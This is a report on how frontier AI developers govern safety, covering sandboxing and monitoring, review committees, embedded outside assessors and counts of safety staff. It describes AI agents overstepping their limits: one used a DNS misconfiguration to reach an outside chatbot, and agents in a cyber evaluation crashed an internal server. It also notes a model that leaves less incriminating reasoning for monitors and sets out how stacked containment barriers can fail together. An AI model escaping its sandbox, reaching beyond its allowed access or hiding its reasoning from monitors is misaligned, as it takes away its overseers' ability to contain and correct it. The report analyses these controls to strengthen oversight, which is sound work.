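During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Each sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, and a further barrier separates the group of computers from the internet. Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack chat, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Isolation then offers much less protection, so alignment and classifiers matter more, and monitors look especially for attempts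 to send confidential data outside the company.

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent working on a search task found a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used the mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August rules gave staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false, so staff either did not consider this alert serious or missed the limit. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

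The company has since built a central switch, called the Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't have to write a stop function into each experiment. Frontier research models also stop if the Control Room fails. The switch removes a technical delay, but most of the delay in September came after a person had started to investigate. The automatic pause that OpenAI now uses when a model reaches the internet addresses that delay more directly.

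Both OpenAI and Anthropic moved engineers to security in the months after the break-in. Not all of these engineers should count as safety staff, since security work ranges from building a sandbox for a model in training, which is safety work, to protecting payroll records, which is not. Guarding the weights is a mixed case because it stops criminals from running the model without safeguards and also stops competitors from copying the product.

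### What a safety case looks like

Isolation, monitoring and alignment each leave some risk, and a safety case is a way to argue that the total is acceptable. Suppose a developer wants to continue a training run. Apart from the 35 seconds, the details of this example are invented:

- **Claim:** the model will not do serious harm over the internet during this run.
- **Evidence:** teams of models spent two weeks trying to escape and failed, monitors caught 98 of 100 staged escapes, and a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds.
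- **Argument:** a model would have to get through three barriers, and if it did, a monitor would almost certainly notice in time to stop it.

The evidence could all be true and the argument still wrong. If each barrier fails against one attempt in 100, and the failures are independent, then

chance that all three fail = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

At that rate, the chance of at least one escape over a million attempts is about 63%, and a large training run involves a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually. The barriers may also share a weakness. If a single badly protected service provides a way around all three, the chance of escape per attempt could be as high as 1 in 100. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer knows that the barriers fail independently, which takes a security engineer's knowledge more than an alignment researcher's.

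On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Full safety cases remain an aspiration, and OpenAI doubts they can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment, so no single team could write the whole document. The proposal still improves on waiting until release, since the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that would never have had a release review.

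### Who writes the system card

A system card contains results from many functions, including preparedness tests, red teaming, alignment tests and sometimes outside assessments. Somebody has to collect them, settle disagreements about wording and decide what is too dangerous to publish. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises system cards and a more formal Safety and Security Model Report, but it does not name the team that writes either. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the formal report for its most capable models needs an update.

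A system card is the company's description of its own work, so it does not count as assurance. Outsiders can check it only if the developer has staff to help them. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, has publicly defended the access that outside assessors receive (Boise State Public Radio). Outsiders also need a researcher who can explain the systems. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident (Boise State Public Radio).

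OpenAI later fired Korbak and two other safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation. Mowshowitz understands the stated reason to be that they improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could make other employees more guarded. A technical contact's job is to share information the company would normally keep private, so unclear limits are a serious problem for anyone in that role.

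### Four outside assessors

The Hugging Face investigation also showed how little investigators can do in a short visit. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

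On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which outsiders work inside the company for longer periods. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Duration and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved employees | Six people for four months; two public reports |
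| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One run at first; a broader study of monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, safety-case documents | Six weeks from early December; a public report |
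| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Apollo Research's task resembles a safety case in reverse. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that it will test: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record from internal use is weak evidence if a model could have planned subversion without leaving a trace that monitors can read. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly how its conditions limited the work.

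Goodfire's role is closer to contract research than to assurance, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work could still make the models safer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### Is this employee-level access?

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and the use of equipment and workspace. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's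 board.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was one of these. If Transluce found similar tendencies in another such model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Contact with employees is limited too. If Apollo Research's team is contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person (Boise State Public Radio). An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to accept those terms. The assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack, although OpenAI lets its own models read it.

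OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the pilot also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly, Boise State Public Radio reports. Mikita Balesni, who was also dismissed, had heard assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" (Mowshowitz). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what outsiders examine.

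The critics are right about the promise. METR said in October that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed. The pilot is still worth having because raw reasoning and records from a training run can reveal failures that tests on a finished product would miss.

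### From invited assessors to auditors

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap that more access alone would not close. The assessors study models, tests and monitors, whereas an auditor would compare the company's conduct with its rules. After the September incident, for example, an auditor could have asked why the work continued for two and a half hours and who had the authority to stop it.

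Security teams are used to such scrutiny. OpenAI has outside auditors check its information-security controls against established standards, and hires people to test its defences. Those standards were developed to protect information from people, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a company can contain an AI agent it has put on its own network.

Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, whereas OpenAI's pilot depends on a chief executive's promise. How useful the required audits are will depend on whether auditors can see incident logs and speak to staff without the company's permission, and whether they know enough about security and alignment to interpret what they find.

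## What do internal safety councils and review committees decide?

Committees at the largest developers weigh much of the evidence on whether to release a model. They judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, but some committees only advise the executives who make the final decision.

### Why separate teams are not enough

Each safety team sees one part of a risk. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed its separate preparedness, research and platform safety teams, then said it had set up its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body to evaluate risk levels, thresholds and safeguards.

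Suppose preparedness staff find that a model can write working exploits. The red team reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, as Astra did. Monitoring staff think they can stop 90% of the attempts that get past the refusals (this figure is invented). Then

share of attempts that succeed = (1 − 0.915) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.0085, or about 1 in 118

No single team could have produced this number. The teams may also disagree about it, since a request worded cleverly enough to get past the refusals might also get past the monitor. Whether 1 in 118 is acceptable depends on how many people will try and how much damage one success would do.

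Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A product team has much more reason to question that overhead than the monitoring team does.

METR lists internal and external oversight among the common elements of frontier safety policies, but companies assign oversight to different kinds of people. A staff advisory group knows the evidence well, but its members work for the executives they advise. An executive council can commit the company to a decision, although some of its members may also be responsible for products. Directors on a board committee can overrule managers, but they work part-time and depend on those managers for information. Some companies instead make one officer accountable so that everyone knows who approved a decision, but that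 person can be wrong or too close to the work.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the Preparedness team would send its reports to the group and the company's leadership, and the board of directors could veto their decisions. Testers would score each model on a four-level scale. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower.

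The April 2025 framework leaves more to judgement. OpenAI dropped the two lowest levels because they had played no part in the actual work. A model past a threshold now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the group decides what is sufficient. The group's members are leaders from different parts of OpenAI, whom the company describes by rank but not by name.

A review normally begins when testers submit a Capabilities Report. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose an alternative, such as a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.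 This is sensible if the group wants executives to listen, but it makes a narrow fix easier to recommend than a long delay.

OpenAI's leadership can reject any of these recommendations, but the group has more direct control over two earlier decisions. It approves the threat models on which the tests are based and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These powers matter because preparedness staff are unlikely to spend months testing for a danger that the group has left out.

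OpenAI also promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits on highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework. This is a useful check because an employee who ran a test can notice more easily than most outsiders if the group misread it.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a different body with a confusingly similar name, the Frontier Risk Council, made up of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). OpenAI described the council as an advisory group that would work with its teams, which is different from reviewing each model before release.

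### The committee above it

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. In 2024, after an internal review, OpenAI made it an independent board committee and gave it the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria (Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*). Altman left the committee that year.

OpenAI's safety panel had four members in November 2025, according to O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the US military's Cyber Command.

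The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a central condition of their agreements with the company. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and according to Not For Private Gain it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all the corporation's board meetings as an observer. In November 2025, the committee's other three members sat on both boards.

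The committee covers more than the Safety Advisory Group does under the Preparedness Framework. Kolter told O'Brien that it considers the whole range of safety and security issues, including chatbots' effect on people's mental health. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions would not cross a threshold for biology or hacking, but the committee could still ask OpenAI to delay its release.

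OpenAI's documents have not kept up with these changes. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework predates the reorganisation, so it does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. The campaigners also object that the Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging threat models, thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI could face penalties under California's frontier AI law for breaking that framework. OpenAI (2026) had in a sense already answered this objection when it published the newer document, which it said was founded on the Preparedness Framework and which refers readers there for details of who decides. Even so, a commitment is harder to drop quietly when breaking it carries a legal penalty.

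### One model, three reviews

In November 2026, OpenAI described the safety review required before each new stage. It had already released GPT-6 Astra by then, but the model's history still shows what reviewers would have to decide at each stage.

During research, reviewers mainly need to know whether the sandboxes and monitors can contain the model. Astra would have been a difficult case even at this stage, because OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI now wants structured documentation before a frontier training run continues, which would give reviewers material to examine before the model is finished.

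The next review decides whether employees can use the model for practical work. Reviewers need to know how the model did on alignment tests and how "monitorable" it is, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Astra tends to write less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did, which would count against it. A reviewer might respond by asking for closer monitoring or giving the model fewer permissions. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

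The final review before release has to account for customers who want to misuse the model. For Astra, this meant restricting what the public version could do. A model can also reach this review and not be released, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI is less clear about who conducts these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Each step requires a safety review, but this wording does not require the group to take part, so staff could apparently approve some moves without the group.

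This flexibility makes sense because a company that trains many experimental models cannot convene its senior leaders for each one, and a group that reviewed everything would soon start to skim. The Preparedness Framework also requires the group's review in important cases. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release needs a Capabilities Report, and so does any agent, even one for internal use, that substantially advances the frontier of capability. The "may be" wording therefore probably matters most for research models and routine internal use.

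That is also where the Hugging Face break-in began. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. A committee could have questioned either decision only if somebody had brought it to them. If a rule listed the events that must go to the Safety Advisory Group, such as any escape from a sandbox, escalation would depend less on tired responders recognising that an event was serious.

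### Google's councils

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three bodies that could review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Two belonged to Google DeepMind and one to Google as a whole.

The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from very powerful AI. It periodically reviewed how the company was carrying out the framework. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the council in April 2025.

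The Responsibility and Safety Council has the broader job of checking research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. A project could therefore come before the council because it might be unfair to people, even if nobody thought it could cause a catastrophe. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work, co-chaired the council at that time.

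The Trust and Compliance Council is part of Google, which has published much less about it. Including it in the framework makes sense because Google sells the models in products that Google DeepMind does not run.

On paper, these councils have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before general release of a model that had reached a critical level. But it listed the three councils after "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so readers could not tell which of them had to approve what. The April 2026 version is vaguer, referring only to an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders can therefore no longer hold a named council to the approval requirement, though the councils may work exactly as before.

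### Anthropic's officer and Trust

Anthropic gives most of the responsibility to individuals. Under its May 2025 policy, staff wrote up the safeguards for a model that might have crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then had to approve its deployment and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The July 2026 policy names the same two decision-makers.

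Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone with that background can understand the evidence without help and is senior enough to argue with the chief executive. But a chief science officer has an interest in the models' success, so this arrangement provides expertise more than independence.

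The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply some of the independence. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it chooses members of the company's board. It can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trustees do not vote on each model. If they thought Anthropic had released a dangerous model, they could request a review or eventually appoint different directors, but the model would already be in use.

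### The launch in India

A review has little value if somebody can launch the model without it. OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed OpenAI's models before deployment. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, the court heard testimony that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 in India without the board's review.

The weakness in this case was that a partner with its own copy of the model, its own engineers and its own customers could launch without waiting for the reviewers, however well they judged evidence. They might have approved the launch if anyone had asked. Written rules do little to prevent this. A developer could build the approval into its software, so that its servers would not run a new model for customers until the reviewers had recorded their consent. This would be harder with a partner that runs the model on its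 own computers, and impossible once the weights were public.

### How the European code divides responsibility

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed, separates four responsibilities that companies often mix together:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. The code has in mind a board committee or another suitably independent body.
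- **Ownership** means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. It falls to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping those executives and checking on their work. An executive such as a chief risk officer can do this, but should not also be in charge of research or products.
- **Assurance** means giving the overseers independent evidence that the whole process is adequate, for example through internal auditors or outside assessors.

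The division is meant to prevent the person who wants to launch a model from also declaring it safe. The companies' existing bodies don't match it exactly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The other entries in the table are an interpretation of what each body does.

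| Responsibility | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | OpenAI Ireland's board in the EU; Safety and Security Committee for the whole company | Unclear; the known councils have executives as leaders | Board of directors, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Ownership | Company leadership | Executives in charge of research and products | Chief executive |
| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council | Responsible Scaling Officer |
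| Assurance | Legal and compliance reviews; outside assessors | Possibly Google's Trust and Compliance Council | Outside reviewers; regular check on whether the company followed its procedures |

OpenAI's choice of an Irish board makes legal sense, since the EU needs someone within its jurisdiction to hold responsible. But directors in Dublin would struggle to supervise a training run in the United States without help from the people who manage it. OpenAI will present important changes to the framework to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee, but the attorneys general gave only the committee an explicit power to halt releases.

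Anthropic's officer is the hardest to classify, because the officer monitors whether the company follows its policy but also approves deployments with the chief executive, which is closer to ownership. If the same person also runs scientific research, the code's separation of these roles largely disappears. Anthropic could reply that reviewers who can't approve or reject anything are easy to ignore, which has been a common complaint among ethics staff and red teamers.

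### Have committees held models back?

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter gave more detail in his 2026 testimony at the Musk trial, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody at OpenAI pushed back.

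This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a committee at a major developer has slowed releases, although it comes from the committee's own chair. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal requests, because a company that expects hard questions will probably prepare better answers before it asks for approval.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected the company. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many models the committee reviewed, how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A two-week delay that led to a better safeguard would be stronger evidence of the committee's influence than a three-month delay for a model that was not ready anyway.

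It is hard to tell from a decision's outcome who was responsible for it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems gave the press convincing reasons, but the committees may have insisted on the decision, agreed to it or merely heard about it.

### What outsiders cannot see

The attorneys general gave the Safety and Security Committee a say over decisions about "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to release the relevant contract language and the board document that defines the committee's authority. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must approve resuming a training run after an incident, for example, or only releasing a product. It is also unknown whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier sandbox failures before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since said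 the committee will oversee its investigation.

The committee also has limited resources. Its four members are part-time directors with other jobs, and as of September 2026 the campaigners had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The members cannot read thousands of pages of test results, so they must rely on summaries from the staff whose work they are supposed to check. In 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that there was reason for cautious optimism, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

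Overlapping boards make independence harder to judge, because most of the people overseeing the corporation for the nonprofit also help to run the corporation. OpenAI had agreed that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months later, it had not named one, but it had appointed two directors to both boards, both of whom run companies that are OpenAI customers. This does not prove that the directors put revenue ahead of safety.

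Outside testing does not fill these gaps. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. It recommends that outside assessors work continuously inside companies, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Its three priorities are how companies monitor their agents, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned. These are good priorities, but an assessor could examine all three without learning whether a committee had been warned about a problem and decided to accept it.

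OpenAI's conditions for its first embedded assessors would make it difficult to report that its leadership had overruled the Safety Advisory Group's advice against a deployment. Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee mentioned such a decision, Apollo Research would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation before it could tell the public. If OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, the assessors could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions.

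## How many people work on safety, and what do they produce?

The number of people working on safety matters because committees can only weigh evidence that someone has had time to gather. Developers rarely disclose this number. The two most useful public figures come from an outside estimate in March 2026 and a director's court testimony that May.

### An estimate from public profiles

The largest AI developers declined to tell Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many people they employed on safety, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

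373 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 3.4%

Olson gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. That leaves 254 for the other three companies together.

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources to find people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or prevent chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Its count included people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws. Many bug hunters are outsiders, so some of the 373 may not belong among the 11,000.

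The method also misses people, as Olson acknowledges. An investigator who tracks criminal groups has good reason not to list the job on LinkedIn, and an engineer who builds classifiers may describe the work as software engineering.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing AI risk as their day job, which it could have shown by publishing its own count. It also said safety was embedded in all its key teams. Publishing a count would not settle that objection, because the dispute is about who should be counted.

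If the crawl missed half the relevant people, the total would be 746, or 6.8% of the workforce, so Olson's main point would hold even with an error that large. The claim that safety looks like a "rounding error" beside spending on more powerful models is weaker, because Olson had figures for people but not for money. Developers spend heavily on computing, and a headcount doesn't show how much of it the safety teams get.

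### An estimate from the witness stand

The other figure comes from Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Kolter listed their groups:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team deals with the Preparedness Framework.
- The alignment team helps train models to "align with human values".
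- The model policy team develops the Model Spec.
- Other teams focus on investigations.

Lawyers also asked about two groups that OpenAI had closed, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Kolter said other teams were doing some of that research. The reported testimony doesn't break down the 200 by group, so OpenAI could have 100 alignment researchers or 20. The list includes no security engineers, lawyers or government-affairs staff.

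### Why the two may disagree

The two figures don't contradict each other outright, because Olson published no separate number for OpenAI. They are still hard to reconcile. If Glass.ai had found 200 people at OpenAI, then

373 − 119 − 200 = 54

would be left for Google DeepMind and xAI combined. That seems too few for a company that describes its safety team as extensive. Glass.ai probably found well under 200 people at OpenAI, very few at Google DeepMind, or both.

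The most likely reason is that Kolter could use the company's own knowledge of its staff, while Glass.ai had to guess from what people put online. Their definitions also differed, with effects in both directions. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure, who aren't mentioned in Kolter's list. Kolter included the people who write the Model Spec, whose profiles might not have looked like safety work to an outsider. OpenAI was also hiring, but two months of hiring is unlikely to explain a large gap.

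Each source had some reason to prefer a particular answer. Olson's column is more striking if the number is small, but it counts bug hunters, whom someone trying to shrink the number would probably leave out. Kolter testified in a case where OpenAI's commitment to safety was in dispute, so a large safety staff helped OpenAI's side. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk had told the court OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. But Kolter was under oath, and an invented number could have been checked against OpenAI's payroll. For OpenAI, 200 is the better figure. The 373 is probably closer to a minimum for the four companies than to a midpoint.

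Later changes at OpenAI made any count of safety staff harder to repeat. In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team that month. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*). If a biologist tested models all summer, a search for "preparedness" in job titles might have counted them in June and missed them in August, even though their job had not changed.

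### Earlier counts at OpenAI

At the end of 2020, OpenAI's main alignment group, apart from interpretability, had seven members. One employee estimated that by 2022 the company had roughly 100 researchers on capabilities (making models more able), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Alignment therefore had about a fifth of the researchers and, since researchers made up around half the organisation, about a tenth of all staff. These figures leave out people in security and in trust and safety, whom OpenAI did not class as researchers.

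In 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than people. The team had about 20 members. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research. For a team that trains and tests models, computing power can matter more than a few extra staff. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

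*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo had left in April, so the later part of his count must rest on what former colleagues said or announced. The departures are well documented, and Goldman names many of the people who left. OpenAI didn't dispute the number, and told Goldman it was proud of its record on safe systems.

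These figures count different groups, so they don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 to 200 in under two years. Kokotajlo counted people who worried about future systems that might escape human control, while Kolter also counted people who make today's ChatGPT refuse requests. Goldman notes that many others at OpenAI were working on the safety of current models in 2024, but nobody published their number.

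### What the definition does to the share

Definitions are easier to compare fairly when the company's size is held constant. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees in March 2026. The site isn't a strong source, so that total is an assumption here.

No published figure covers everyone at OpenAI who reduces harm as part of another job, such as an infrastructure engineer who maintains sandboxes. The last two rows of the table are therefore based on an invented estimate that one in ten of the other 4,300 employees, or 430 people, spends a quarter of the working week on safety.

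| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 4,500 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on long-term risks only | 16 | 0.4% | Kokotajlo's count of August 2024, assumed unchanged |
| Everyone in a safety group | 200 | 4.4% | Kolter's testimony of May 2026 |
| Safety groups, plus the hours others spend on safety | 308 | 6.8% | Invented: 200 + 430 × 0.25 |
| Everyone who does any safety work | 630 | 14% | Invented: 200 + 430 |

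The largest share in the example is about forty times the smallest, and the difference comes entirely from how safety work is defined. A critic and a company spokesperson can therefore quote very different numbers and both be honest. The right definition depends on the question, but a figure given without its definition is close to useless.

When a company says that safety is everyone's job, it encourages people to judge its effort by headcount, which can overstate the time spent on safety. The last two rows show that the combined time of 430 people amounts to about 108 full-time jobs. Their managers may also judge them mainly on other work.

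The share also changes as a company grows. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If all the new staff were in sales and engineering, the 200 people in safety groups would fall from 4.4% of the company to 2.5%. OpenAI would need about 356 to keep the share steady. The absolute number is worth tracking too, because the amount of testing a new model needs doesn't depend on how many salespeople the company has.

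The absolute number can change quickly, as it has at Anthropic. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It then began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If Glass.ai's count of 119 was right and included none of these people, the number has at least doubled. But a newly transferred pre-training engineer isn't yet an experienced alignment researcher, and Anthropic could move people back once the next model is in training, so a count on one date can't show whether the increase will last.

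Some jobs are hard to classify even with a full staff list. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an opening for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI has since taken the advertisement down. The person hired would have helped with threat reports, safety publications and workshops, and explained the impact of OpenAI's safety work to executives and the public. Although the job is on an investigations team, the kind Kolter included, it is closer to communications, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't catch people misusing a model.

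### What the staff produce

Headcount measures effort, but a small group can sometimes have a very large effect. Olson complains that one person was the primary author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution for Claude, yet that document shapes how Claude treats every user. Olson also mentions that roughly a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, formed the core team behind Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Olson uses the example to show how much publicity a small humanitarian project can attract, but it also shows why a low headcount is poor evidence of low output. Other work can't be done by so few people. For example, reviewing flagged conversations takes more hours when there are more conversations.

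The outputs are hard to compare because people use them differently. A paper lets researchers elsewhere test a method or a finding. A rule, such as a line in the Model Spec, has an effect only if trainers get the model to follow it. A training method may affect hundreds of millions of users without being published.

Developers also publish system cards, which xAI calls model cards, according to Axios. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch until he resigned in autumn 2026. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, identifies Robinson as the lead writer of the Astra card and quotes a resignation essay that accuses AI companies of not being nearly careful enough. The number of cards is a poor measure of output because a developer that releases more models publishes more cards, and a thorough card counts the same as a thin one.

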